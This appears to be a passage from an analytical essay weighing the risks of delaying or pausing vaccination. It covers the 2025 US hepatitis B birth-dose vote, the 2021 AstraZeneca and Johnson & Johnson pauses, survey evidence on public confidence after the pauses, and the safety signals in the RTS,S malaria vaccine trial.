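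CDC's *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants* (2025) gives the reasons for the recommendation. Only about 0.5% of pregnant women in the United States carry the virus, and the country was unusual among rich countries with little hepatitis B in vaccinating every newborn. One presenter, Cynthia Nevison, argued that the birth dose had probably contributed little to the fall in acute cases since 1985, and that blood screening, safer dialysis and needle exchanges had contributed more. In September the committee had also recommended testing every pregnant woman.

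Acute cases are a poor measure of what the birth dose prevents, because infected newborns seldom fall ill at the time and the damage to their livers shows up decades later. The comparison with other rich countries is a better argument, but vaccinating only the babies of infected mothers is safe only if a country reliably finds those mothers. The CDC already recommended a test in every pregnancy, but 12% to 16% of pregnant American women went without one.

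Test results are also sometimes recorded wrongly. CIDRAP's *Here's what removal of the hepatitis B birth dose will look like*, an opinion article against the change, describes a woman who tested positive but whose hospital record read negative. Her daughter got a first dose at two and a half months but was already infected. The Immunization Action Coalition, a US vaccination charity, documented more than 500 similar transmissions between 1999 and 2002. Under the 2025 recommendation, a hospital would have treated this mother as having tested negative.

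Noele Nelson, a hepatitis researcher at Cornell, objected that the committee relied on infection rates that are low because of vaccination. *Hepatitis B Vaccination at Birth* (2026), a review in *Pediatrics*, credits infant vaccination with a 99% fall in childhood infections.

### Why the estimates run from 29 deaths to several hundred

Days before the vote, Nelson, Eric Hall of Oregon Health & Science University and colleagues released *Economic evaluation of delaying the infant hepatitis B vaccination schedule*. Their model covers the 3.6 million babies born in the US in 2024, each of whom can catch the virus up to the age of 18 and may then develop chronic infection, cirrhosis or liver cancer. The figures below are the extra deaths, over a lifetime, from applying each delay to one year's births.

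| Babies who wait | First dose at 2 months | First dose at 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mother tested negative | 29 | 50 |
| Mother tested negative or was never tested | 482 | 744 to 788 |

Most of the difference comes from the untested mothers. If 14% of mothers go untested, about 3.1 million babies remain in the first row. A two-month delay causes 90 extra infections among them, or one for every 35,000 babies. A second model, published by Lind and colleagues in *JAMA Pediatrics* in April 2026, gives a comparable figure for the untested group, implying one more infection for about every 640 babies left without a birth dose.

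The committee kept the birth dose for babies of untested mothers, so it did not vote for the policy in the second row. The estimate of 482 deaths applies to the vote only if hospitals treat untested mothers as if they had tested negative. Citing 29 deaths instead assumes that hospitals will keep the two groups apart, which they failed to do in 1999. It also assumes that every baby of a tested mother will wait, but the vote left parents free to choose the birth dose.

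Lind and colleagues treated hospitals' behaviour as the main variable. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Universal hepatitis B birth-dose removal could increase neonatal infections, modeling study finds* (2026) reports that, with 86% of mothers tested, about 1,292 newborns a year would be infected even if the CDC recommended the dose for everyone. If the recommendation changed and coverage among babies of untested mothers fell to 10%, close to the low point after 1999, there would be 628 more infections. If coverage stayed at 80%, there would be 69 more (range 32 fewer to 190 more). If a quarter of infected newborns die early, that means about 160 extra deaths at 10% coverage and 17 at 80%.

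More testing could make up the difference, as the committee hoped, but nearly all pregnant women would need a test. Lind's team calculated that if coverage among babies of untested mothers fell to 10%, 98% of pregnant women would need testing, which means over 400,000 more women a year. If coverage stayed at 80%, 90% would need testing, or over 100,000 more women a year.

The estimates also depend on whether children who start late finish the course. The figure of 29 deaths is for children who get every later dose on time. ContagionLive's *Delaying the Birth Dose of Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025) gives 62 deaths for a two-month delay and 163 for a delay to age 12. These figures seem to be for the same babies of tested mothers, but with some missing later doses. If so, incomplete courses about double the deaths from the short delay and triple those from the long one.

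A third model, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, estimates how many children would still be unprotected at age 20. According to ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable*, Amir Mohareb of Mass General Brigham and colleagues modeled 3.6 million babies under three policies for those whose mothers had tested negative for hepatitis B.

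| Policy | Unprotected at age 20 | Increase in chronic infections over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone vaccinated at birth | 232,000 | |
| Everyone starts at two months | 474,000 | 19% |
| Parents decide with a doctor | 1.8 million | 83% |

The two-month delay leaves another 242,000 children unprotected, about 7% of the year's births. Leaving the choice to parents does far more harm in this model than a fixed delay, because many children never start vaccination. Mohareb says the increase of more than 80% holds even under the most optimistic conditions. That claim is hard to accept without knowing how he chose the uptake. Having half of all children unprotected at 20 would be a very steep fall in protection for a country where about two-thirds of newborns still got the vaccine within a day of birth in mid-2026, and where many of the others will get it later.

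There is good reason to expect some loss, but it is hard to measure. Nelson points out that children who start the course late are less likely to finish it. But some of their parents were reluctant about vaccines and would have skipped later doses under any schedule. Comparing early and late starters therefore exaggerates a rule's effect on families who would have accepted the birth dose. The fall in coverage in 1999 is better evidence of a rule's effect, since it came right after the authorities changed their advice.

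All three models stop counting new infections by about age 20. The *JAMA Pediatrics* version of Hall's model also leaves out infections that the children pass on to others, according to Pharmacy Times (2026). Both omissions make the delay look less harmful than it is.

### The harm side when nobody has documented a death

The rotavirus model compared estimated vaccine deaths with lives saved. No deaths caused by the hepatitis B birth dose are on record, and Hall and his co-authors included none in their model. They also left out the cost of handling milder reactions, such as examining a newborn with an unexplained fever, and argued that including it would hardly change the result.

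The risk of death may be above zero even if no deaths have been recorded. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, a standard rule puts its highest plausible risk at about 3 divided by *n*. Roughly 27 million American babies have had a birth dose over the past ten years, so if investigators would have recognised every death it caused, the risk is at most about 0.1 per million. If they would have recognised only one in ten, the risk could be as high as 1.1 per million.

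The break-even figure is higher than either, at about 9 deaths per million babies (range 2 to 17), based on Hall's 29 deaths among 3.1 million. Even if every child finished the course, the delay would be justified on deaths alone only if the birth dose killed about 9 babies per million who would have survived the same vaccine two months later.

The last condition matters a lot because a baby who waits still gets the injection, as happens after a pause that ends with the same vaccine. Waiting prevents only harm specific to the first weeks of life, and the *Pediatrics* review found no gain in safety from a later first dose. Only children who never get the vaccine avoid its risk altogether, and they remain unprotected against the virus.

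The first of two better arguments for caution is that a vaccine death might be impossible to recognise. About 13,000 American babies die in their first month each year, and 20 or so extra deaths that looked like ordinary ones would not stand out. The limit of 0.1 per million depends on doctors recognising vaccine deaths, so the real protection against missing them is research that compares babies vaccinated at different ages.

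The second is about timing. A baby killed by an injection would lose nearly 80 years of life. Someone who dies of liver cancer at 55 after catching the virus at birth loses about 25, and medicine may have found a cure by then. Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the break-even risk from 9 to about 3 per million, and the chance of a cure lowers it further. The birth dose is still the better choice unless it carries a risk that the safety record makes unlikely. Its margin is thinner than the count of deaths suggests, though still wide for babies of untested mothers.

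Researchers can also look for unknown harms by counting deaths from every cause. The *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) describes a trial in Guinea-Bissau that will compare newborns who receive the birth dose with newborns who receive a placebo, and will record all illness and death in early life. Researchers don't have to decide which deaths the vaccine caused, because the two groups should otherwise be alike. The same count would also show unexpected benefits.

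The investigators revised the plan to include testing mothers for hepatitis B and HIV, and the University of Southern Denmark formally approved it on 7 October 2026. A trial of feasible size could detect an effect of several deaths per thousand babies, but not the few per million that the American decision depends on. Babies in Guinea-Bissau also face very different risks from babies in the United States.

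### The court case

The committee's vote is not in force. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued Kennedy in July 2025, and on 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, stayed the vote. He also stayed the new members' appointments, their other votes, and a January 2026 CDC memo that cut the number of routine childhood vaccines. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* explains that the order restored the June 2024 childhood schedule, which includes a birth dose for every baby.

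Murphy found that the government had probably broken the law in choosing the committee, which by statute must be fairly balanced. He thought only six of its 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. He did not compare deaths under the two policies. His order is preliminary, and he has yet to decide the case.

The government appealed only the part of Murphy's ruling about the appointments (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*), so the stay on the hepatitis B vote is not in dispute. Three appeal judges heard arguments on 6 October, and some questioned whether Murphy had justified blocking the members. The committee had not met since his ruling, and the government's lawyer said it could not resume work until Kennedy could appoint new members. A win for the government would let him do so, and a new committee could vote on the birth dose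 again.

President Trump responded to the legal setback with an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. A federal judge in California has let a group of states proceed with their own challenge to the cuts. In October the CDC's website again advised the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants. As of 3 December, the litigation was still unresolved, according to Levin-Scherz (2026), *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*.

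Reinstating the recommendation has not restored coverage. In the records of 1.3 million American babies, Nina Masters of the health-data company Truveta and colleagues found that the share vaccinated against hepatitis B within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% by June 2026. The decline began in mid-2023, before the vote, so the vote can't have started it. In *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, Masters (2026) links the decline to parents' growing hesitancy about vaccines.

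The share of babies getting the birth dose after their mothers had tested positive fell around the time of the vote. It was 97% to 98% from 2020 to 2025 and 93.9% in the first half of 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Hepatitis B vaccination among newborns fell to 65.6%, study finds* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the vote caused the drop. But if the lower rate lasted a year, about 650 more babies of infected mothers would miss the dose on their first day, although no one had proposed delaying it for them.

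## Pausing while a safety signal is investigated

Calculating a break-even delay requires an estimate of the vaccine's risk, and in mid-March 2021 regulators had no such estimate for VITT. They had a handful of reports of an unusual illness and a few days to decide whether to keep vaccinating while they investigated.

### Seven cases against an expected one

By 9 March 2021, doctors had reported 22 clots of all kinds among 3 million people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), or 7.3 per million. The EMA pointed out that at least as many clots would occur among the same number of people in the general population. On 15 March, Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, recommended suspending the vaccine because of seven severe clots in the veins of the brain, three of them fatal, among 1.6 million German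 recipients, a lower rate of 4.4 per million.

Clots in the brain's veins were more worrying than ordinary clots because they are so much rarer. At the French rate of deep vein thrombosis, about 110 of any 1.6 million people would develop an ordinary clot in a fortnight without a vaccine. If a vaccine caused six more, nobody would notice, since chance alone shifts a count of that size by ten or so in either direction. For clots in the brain's veins, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ* (2021) puts the expected number at about one in the 14 days after 1.6 million vaccinations, so six more would be a sevenfold increase.

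The count of 22 clots was also poor evidence that the vaccine was harmless, because doctors were evidently reporting only a small share of the clots they saw. Three million people should have had roughly 200 ordinary clots in a fortnight. Some had only just been vaccinated, but that could explain only part of the gap.

To find how surprising seven cases are, suppose the vaccine has no effect and the cases are independent of one another. If the expected number is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* cases follows the Poisson distribution:

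*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

With *m* = 1, the probabilities of zero to six cases add up to 99.992%, so the probability of seven or more is 0.008%, or about one in 12,000.

The result depends on the expected number of cases, which was itself a guess. If the true figure were two, the chance of seven or more cases would be one in 220, and if it were three, one in 30. One of the seven patients seems to have fallen ill on day 16, outside the 14-day window. Without that patient, the chance of six or more cases when one is expected is about one in 1,700. Regulators also watch many illnesses at once. If they tracked a thousand independent ones, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one would look as extreme as the German clots by luck.

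Other facts made the signal stronger than the calculation suggests. The expected number covered all brain clots, but these patients also had low platelet counts, a combination that is very rare. All the patients were between about 20 and 50. The outside specialists the institute consulted unanimously agreed that there was a pattern and that a link with the vaccine was not implausible.

The institute then had to explain why Germany had gone on vaccinating on Friday 12 March and stopped on Monday 15 March. Its answer was that Friday's count had been within the expected range and that two more cases had arrived on Monday. But seven minus two is five, and five cases against one expected already has a chance of only one in 270. A likelier explanation is that nobody had yet separated the brain clots from the rest. The previous week's cases had looked like ordinary clots, according to the German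 account of the decision in The Local's *Why has German decided to suspend use of the AstraZeneca jab?*

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) ran similar comparisons for the whole region. By 16 March doctors had reported five cases of disseminated intravascular coagulation, in which clots form throughout the small vessels, among recipients under 50. The EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) puts the expected number below one, and at that rate the chance of five or more cases is at most one in 270. It also notes that the background rate is hard to estimate, partly because COVID-19 itself causes clotting disorders.

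### Who paused and who carried on

Austria acted first, withdrawing a single batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine on 7 March. Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the vaccine on 11 March. By the next day, Bulgaria had also suspended it, and Italy, Estonia, Latvia, Luxembourg and Lithuania had blocked the same batch as Austria, the journalist Hoecklin (2021) reported in *Benefits of AstraZeneca Vaccine Outweigh Risks, Say EMA and WHO Officials*. Blocking a batch delays few vaccinations (this one held a million doses for 17 countries), but it protects people only if that batch has a manufacturing fault, and the EMA had found no sign of one.

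On 12 March, Germany and France were still using the vaccine. Both were short of doses, and infections were rising. Jens Spahn, the German health minister, said that day that the benefits were greater than the risks, but on 15 March he suspended the vaccine. By 16 March, 17 EU countries had suspended it. On 18 March the EMA's safety committee concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and that a causal link was "not proven, but is possible". Most governments resumed using the vaccine within days.

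| Country | March 2021 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Paused on 11 March | Stopped using the vaccine on 14 April |
| Norway | Paused on 11 March | Never resumed, and used other vaccines |
| Iceland | Paused on 11 March | Moved towards using it only in older people |
| Sweden | Paused by 16 March | Moved towards using it only in older people |
| Germany | Paused on 15 March | Restricted it to priority groups and people over 60 from 31 March, and dropped the age limit in early May to speed up vaccination |
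| Italy and Spain | Paused by 16 March | Resumed, then restricted it to older people |
| United Kingdom | Never paused | Later preferred other vaccines for younger adults |

These countries mostly had the same reports. They differed in how much virus was circulating, how many other vaccines they could get and, apparently, how much risk they would tolerate. Pugh and colleagues complain that governments were not transparent about how they decided, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered most in any one country.

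The countries that paused also relied on evidence from those that didn't. On 7 April the EMA concluded that the clots were a very rare side effect, using the 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, in the European database by 22 March. Many of the vaccinations behind that count were given in the UK. If every country had stopped on 11 March, cases would have kept appearing for a few weeks among people already vaccinated, but the evidence would have grown more slowly. Thailand postponed its first AstraZeneca injections on 12 March, and the virologist Yong Poovarawan said there, "We are delaying to let others prove" whether the vaccine or one batch was to blame.

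### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause differs from a withdrawal because the authority expects to learn more before making a final decision. Decision analysts measure the value of this information by comparing the best result the authority can expect if it decides now with the result it can expect if it learns more first.

In an invented case, an authority is about to vaccinate a million people when a safety signal appears. The authority thinks there is an 80% chance that the vaccine kills 2 people per million and a 20% chance that it kills 40. Another vaccine without this side effect will arrive in ten weeks. The disease kills one in a million unprotected people each week. A one-week review will establish the first vaccine's true risk.

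| Course | Deaths if the vaccine kills 2 (80% likely) | Deaths if the vaccine kills 40 (20% likely) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 2 | 40 | 9.6 |
| Wait ten weeks for the other vaccine | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pause for a week, then decide | 3 | 10 | 4.4 |

Without a review, the authority has to choose the same course whether the risk is small or large, and it can expect about ten deaths whichever course it picks. After a week's pause, it can resume if the risk turns out to be small, with one death from the disease and two from the vaccine, or keep waiting if the risk turns out to be large. An instant answer would reduce expected deaths to 3.6, preventing 6 deaths per million, and the delay reduces that benefit by only 0.8.

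The advantage of pausing shrinks as the review gets longer. At seven and a half weeks, pausing is no better than carrying on. A review that lasts years, like the pilot of the first malaria vaccine, can be justified only under very different conditions.

The advantage of pausing also disappears if the review can't change the decision. Suppose the disease killed ten people per million each week. Waiting for the other vaccine would then lead to 100 deaths per million, far more than 40, so the authority would carry on whatever the review found. Pausing for a week would lead to ten more deaths per million with no benefit. If the disease killed only one person per million every ten weeks, waiting for the other vaccine would lead to one death per million, and the authority should switch at once without the review.

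The example assumes that clinics catch up after the pause. If they can't, people further back in the queue also wait an extra week, and that delay cancels the gain from pausing once there are seven more groups of a million. The review helps those later groups whether or not vaccination stops in the meantime, so the pause only delays their protection.

For Germany, this reasoning gives different answers for different ages. Three deaths in 1.6 million is a rate of 1.9 per million, but with so few deaths, the underlying rate could plausibly have been as high as about 5.5. If doctors had reported only half the deaths, it might have been as high as 11. One week without a vaccine in early March carried about the same risk of death for English people in their late fifties. If older Germans faced a similar danger, a review could hardly have justified delaying their vaccinations by more than a week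 or so.

For people in their twenties, the review could easily have changed the decision. At Italian death rates, their risk of dying from COVID-19 would have taken about nine weeks to match even 1.9 deaths per million. Pausing only for younger adults would therefore have kept most of the investigation's value and avoided most of the harm from delay. The German cases supported this approach, since none of the patients was much over 50. The suspension nevertheless covered all ages and both doses. Germany began treating age groups differently two weeks later.

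The review was at least quick. The institute told the public on 16 March to expect a first result that week, and it came two days later. But the EMA's finding of a possible link went little further than what the German regulator had already said, and the stronger conclusion came in April. The three days mainly produced a common official interpretation of existing reports, which may have been useful to governments even though it gave them little information about the size of the risk.

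### The precautionary principle

Spahn called the suspension "a purely precautionary measure". Pugh and colleagues connect such decisions with the Wingspread statement, a well-known version of the precautionary principle. Under it, authorities should act against an activity that threatens health or the environment even if cause and effect are not fully established scientifically, and those who want the activity to continue must prove that it is safe.

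The simplest way to apply this to vaccines is the rule that Pugh and his co-authors call Simple Precaution, which gives avoiding harm from the vaccine "lexical priority" over any benefit of continuing to use it. The term comes from dictionary order, in which later letters count only when the earlier ones match. Under Simple Precaution, one expected death from the vaccine outweighs any number of deaths that it would prevent.

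The rule has some appeal. When a harm first appears, its worst plausible size may be many times what the early reports suggest. The people at risk are healthy, and nobody has warned them. The German regulator made this point when people asked why seven clots caused so much concern, since contraceptive pills also cause fatal clots. The pill is available only on prescription, doctors must tell women about the risk, and the product information lists it. The product information for AstraZeneca's vaccine did not list brain clots. Supporters also argue that putting safety first protects public trust, and that little is lost if people can have another vaccine instead.

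But the rule leaves out the people who die because of the pause. Pugh and colleagues write that "You *can* be too careful" about one risk if that leaves people exposed to a much greater one. An epidemic also threatens health, and there is far less doubt that it causes harm. If the principle applied to both threats, it would require authorities both to stop vaccinating and to continue. Applying it only to the vaccine requires a further argument that deaths an authority causes matter more than deaths it allows.

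The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman describes a similar strategy for medical trials, which is to choose the design whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks it is unsuitable in a public health crisis, when leaving people untreated can be catastrophic. In much of Europe in March 2021, the worst plausible outcome for an older person came from the pause.

The good arguments for caution don't depend on the lexical rule. The calculation can include the chance that the harm is worse than it looks, like the 20% chance of 40 deaths in the invented case, and that chance can make a short pause the best choice. If a warning is missing, a regulator can issue one the same day. Someone who thinks vaccine deaths matter more can give them a larger but finite weight. For English people in their late fifties, a vaccine death would have had to count at least five times as much as a COVID-19 death for the vaccine's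 risk to outweigh the benefit of four weeks of protection.

### Warning, partial suspension or full suspension

Regulators therefore have more choices than pausing or carrying on. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* (Maro, Fryback and colleagues, 2014) compared four options for a flu pandemic in the United States: doing nothing, warning the public without changing the advice, suspending vaccination only for people at higher risk of the side effect, and suspending it for everyone.

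In 1976, the US government vaccinated people against a swine flu that never spread beyond the army base at Fort Dix. The government stopped the programme after ten weeks because Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, seemed about seven times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. Many saw the programme as a failure, and public confidence suffered.

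The researchers simulated two side effects that trials might miss: fever-related seizures in children aged five or under, at 150 extra cases per 100,000 doses, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, at 40 extra cases per million. A monitoring system covering 4.3 million vaccinated people usually detected the seizures after two months. It usually took six months to detect Guillain-Barré syndrome, and missed it in a tenth of the runs. The researchers then ran an epidemic model with each signal and each response, for both a mild and a severe pandemic.

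Six physicians who had served on federal vaccine committees chose the weights for combining the results into one score. For a severe pandemic, they gave 66% of the weight to preventing flu, 25% to later willingness to be vaccinated, 7% to Guillain-Barré syndrome and 1% to seizures.

A warning alone was the most consistently preferred response. In the mild pandemic, suspending vaccination only for high-risk people (partial suspension) usually tied with it. In one such run, the warning prevented about 2,000 more hospital admissions than partial suspension but led to 24 more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Doing nothing was never preferred. General suspension was never preferred in the mild pandemic, and in the severe one it tied with a warning only when a Guillain-Barré signal arrived four or five months into the campaign. Giving all four criteria equal weight greatly increased the importance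 of side effects, and partial suspension then beat a warning in the mild pandemic.

These rankings depend heavily on guesses about public behaviour. By the time a signal appeared, most vaccinations or most infections had often already happened, so the responses differed little in flu cases, and their effect on later vaccination determined the ranking. The six physicians had estimated that effect without data. On average, they expected a general suspension to cut later vaccination by about 13% after a mild pandemic but by only 7% after a severe one, roughly the same as a warning. It isn't obvious why the difference between a suspension and a warning should vanish. Maro and colleagues call these estimates the weakest part of their model, and cite Australian evidence that a partial suspension can do more damage than their panel assumed.

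None of the four responses was a short pause followed by a review, so the model doesn't capture the value of waiting for information. It is more useful as a reminder that a warning is also a response and often provides most of the benefit.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

Americans faced the same question a month after Europe. On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the FDA asked clinics to pause the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six women aged 18 to 48, out of about 6.8 million recipients, developed brain clots with low platelets. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April. By then they knew of 15 cases in about 8 million doses, all of them in women, most under 50.

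American regulators had stronger grounds for suspicion than the Germans had in March, because the EMA had just accepted that a vaccine of the same type as Johnson & Johnson's caused the same illness. They also had better substitutes. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines made up the great majority of American doses, and within weeks supply exceeded demand. Someone who lost a Johnson & Johnson appointment could often find another vaccine quickly, though some people lost the convenience of a single dose.

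The delay left people who couldn't find another vaccine at risk of severe COVID-19. In *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, the CDC counted 20.6 COVID-19 hospital admissions per 100,000 adults between 1 March and 17 April, or about 30 per million each week. There were about 2 clots per million doses. Averaged over all adults, less than a day without protection therefore carried as much risk of hospital admission as the injection did of a clot, although the two risks were much closer for young women. New infections were averaging almost 70,000 a day and rising.

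The committee advised resuming use in all adults, with a warning about the clots. The pause had more than doubled the number of known cases in ten days and alerted doctors to a disorder that needs unusual treatment. As in Europe, a warning alone could have achieved much of this, but because so many other doses were available, stopping did much less harm than it would have in Germany or France.

### What the pauses did to public confidence

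Supporters of a pause thought it would build trust by reassuring people that regulators were watching, and opponents thought it would damage trust and frighten people away from all vaccines. Researchers have since tested these claims mainly with surveys that were already running when the suspensions happened.

Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022), in *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, used answers that 35,390 unvaccinated people in the EU and the UK gave online between 12 February and 28 March 2021. They counted people as hesitant if they said they were unlikely to accept a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared the change in hesitancy in 17 countries that suspended AstraZeneca with the change in 11 that didn't (difference-in-differences). Hesitancy rose by 7.5 percentage points more in the suspending countries, or 5.3 points more after adjusting for age, education, trust in institutions and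 experience of COVID-19. The larger figure may be closer to the full effect, because if suspensions made people trust institutions less, adjusting for trust removes part of that effect.

*Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) used daily surveys in eight countries from 10 to 16 March. Agreement to follow official advice to get vaccinated fell by 11 points after 10 March in the five countries that suspended the vaccine that week, and by 1 point in the three that didn't. Part of the fall came before a country's own suspension, which suggests that Denmark's decision worried people in Germany and Italy. When their own governments followed, acceptance fell by another 7 points. The baseline is weak because it is a single day with roughly 70 respondents per country. If acceptance was unusually high that day, the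 measured fall would be too large.

The results conflict most directly in Denmark. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* followed 1,491 Danes from February to late March and found willingness at 89.3% before the suspension and 89.2% after it. Petersen and his co-authors object that acceptance had been rising until 10 March, so a February baseline could hide a fall. That is plausible, but they also mention separate daily Danish data from a yes-or-no question, which show no fall either. Their own question let people answer "somewhat agree" or "neither", so the suspension may have made Danes less certain about vaccination without making many of them refuse.

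Danes distrusted AstraZeneca's vaccine, rating its safety at 5.4 out of 10, compared with 8.3 for Pfizer's. Such distrust matters less if people can switch vaccines, and one Italian study, by Deiana and colleagues, found that the suspension moved people towards Pfizer's.

The duration of the effect is harder to establish. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, compared hesitancy week by week and found a rise of 4 points in the week after the suspensions, but little sign of it afterwards. The rise was more than 8 points larger among people with low trust in science than among those with high trust, who barely reacted. Their data, from more than 35,000 Europeans in early 2021, probably come from the same survey that Agosti's team used, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. Petersen's April figures also show some recovery.

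*Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) gives the most dramatic estimate for the end of the pause. It compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey just before the EMA's press conference on 18 March with people who answered just after it. Willingness to be vaccinated was about 33% before and 82% after. The EMA's reassurance may well have increased willingness, but it is hard to believe that it did so by this much. The main estimate depends on 128 people, and the margin of error runs from 21 to 83 points. The study also can't separate the effect of the EMA's words from that of the decisions of 15 governments to resume vaccination within hours.

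People in countries that kept using the vaccine also read news of the suspensions. The University of Stirling's *AstraZeneca suspension did not impact vaccine intentions* reports that the British public's intentions to get vaccinated did not change when the story made the front pages. That fits the small change Petersen's team found outside the suspending countries.

The evidence on actual vaccination is weaker than the evidence on intentions. Jain and Lorgelly found no clear effect on first doses. They found 1.5 points fewer completed courses in countries that paused, but that difference could also be due to chance. They concluded that regulators should not abandon their usual procedures merely for fear of damaging confidence. But their margin of error on first doses is wide enough to hide most of the effect that Agosti's team found. They also left out Denmark and Norway, which had the longest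 suspensions. Twelve of their 28 countries later adopted age limits, which could have blurred the comparison, although excluding those 12 gave similar results.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed internet users every day from 30 March to 13 May, a period that included the American pause. Among unvaccinated respondents, the hesitant share rose by 0.7 points a day before the pause, by 0.4 points a day during it, and not at all afterwards. The rise before the pause is probably due mostly to willing people getting vaccinated and leaving the group. Of all respondents, 68% were unvaccinated before the pause, 64% during it and 61% afterwards, and about 62%, 67% and 66% of those were hesitant. Hesitant unvaccinated people therefore made up 42%, 43% and 40% of all respondents, so the pause made little difference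 on this measure.

Hesitancy did not follow the average in every group. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, it had been falling before the pause and rose during it. A third of all respondents had not heard of the pause. Those it put off were less willing to have any COVID-19 vaccine, not only Johnson & Johnson's. The study had no comparison country, and only 5% to 7% of the people who saw the survey agreed to take it.

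To weigh a loss of confidence against the other effects of a pause, an authority has to estimate how many deaths that loss would cause. Among English people in their late fifties, a week's delay led to about 10.5 deaths per million. If a pause also led 5% of them to refuse vaccination for one week, there would be about half a death more per million. If the same 5% stayed unvaccinated for half a year at that death rate, there would be about 14 more deaths per million, which exceeds the toll of a week's delay. Most of the European surveys stopped within weeks of the suspensions, too early to distinguish brief refusals from lasting ones.

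## Waiting years for certainty: the first malaria vaccine

European regulators reviewed the AstraZeneca vaccine within days. RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, received a favourable opinion from the EMA in July 2015 but was not recommended for general use until October 2021, more than six years later. During that time malaria, a parasitic disease spread by mosquitoes, kept killing young children in Africa. Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, estimates that it killed 475,000 children under five there in 2021.

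The RTS,S vaccine, made by GSK, trains the immune system to attack the parasite soon after a mosquito injects it, before it multiplies in the blood. In January 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a large pilot instead of general use. It wanted to know whether clinics could deliver four doses, some of them outside the usual vaccination visits, and whether three possible harms seen in the vaccine's main trial were real.

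### The signals in the trial

The trial ran from 2009 to 2014 at 11 centres in seven African countries. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* (Guerra Mendoza, Garric and colleagues, 2019) describes its safety results. Researchers randomly assigned 8,922 children aged 5 to 17 months to one of three groups and followed them for about four years. One group received four doses of RTS,S, another received three doses and then a different vaccine, and the control group received only other vaccines, mostly against rabies. RTS,S reduced malaria cases by 36% and severe cases by 32%. But vaccinated children had more meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, and more cerebral malaria, which puts a child into a coma. Vaccinated girls also died more often than girls in the control group.

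| Children first vaccinated at 5 to 17 months | Four doses of RTS,S | Three doses of RTS,S | Control vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 2,976 | 2,972 | 2,974 |
| Meningitis cases | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Cerebral malaria cases | 19 | 24 | 10 |
| Girls who died | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Boys who died | 1.7% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

If the vaccine had no effect on meningitis, each of the 22 cases was equally likely to occur in any group, and the control group would have one case or none in about one trial in 600. But if investigators tracked a hundred independent illnesses, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 15%.

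Other details also suggested that the excess was due to chance. Meningitis cases appeared throughout the four years, did not cluster after the injections, and were caused by several different bacteria. Infants who started vaccination at 6 to 12 weeks showed no excess, with 5 and 7 cases in the two vaccine groups and 6 in the control group. Those 6 cases came from 2,179 infants over about three years. At that rate, the older control group should have had about ten cases, as many as each of the older vaccine groups had. The anomaly may therefore have been that the older control group had only one case, through luck or because the rabies vaccine gave some protection against brain infections, as Guerra Mendoza and her co-authors speculate.

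The cerebral malaria count was less reliable. A computer rule based on coma scores had picked out the 53 cases after the trial. Two outside experts rejected 24 of them and found eight others. This left 37 possible cases, split 10, 18 and 9 among the three groups, with little difference between the four-dose group and the control group. Before the fourth dose, when both vaccine groups had received identical injections, the rule had identified 7 cases in one and 15 in the other.

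Nobody had planned to compare deaths by sex. The girls died of many different causes, including injuries, and their deaths did not cluster after vaccination. The trial's doctors attributed none of the deaths to the vaccine. Control girls had the lowest death rate of any group, which again suggests that the comparison group had unusually few deaths by chance.

### Why chance was not a safe assumption

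These arguments made chance the most likely explanation, but if the difference among the older girls was real, RTS,S led to about 11 more deaths per 1,000 girls, more than a thousand times the highest early estimate for VITT. One possible mechanism was that a child whom the vaccine protects early in life may build up less natural immunity and fall more seriously ill later. Some Danish researchers had also reported higher death rates among girls after five other vaccines that, like RTS,S, contain no live organism.

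The trial could not show how many deaths the vaccine prevented, either. Its participants had such good medical care that, at one site, they were 70% less likely to die than other local children, whichever vaccines they received. Decision-makers therefore had to weigh a possible increase in deaths against only a reduction in illness.

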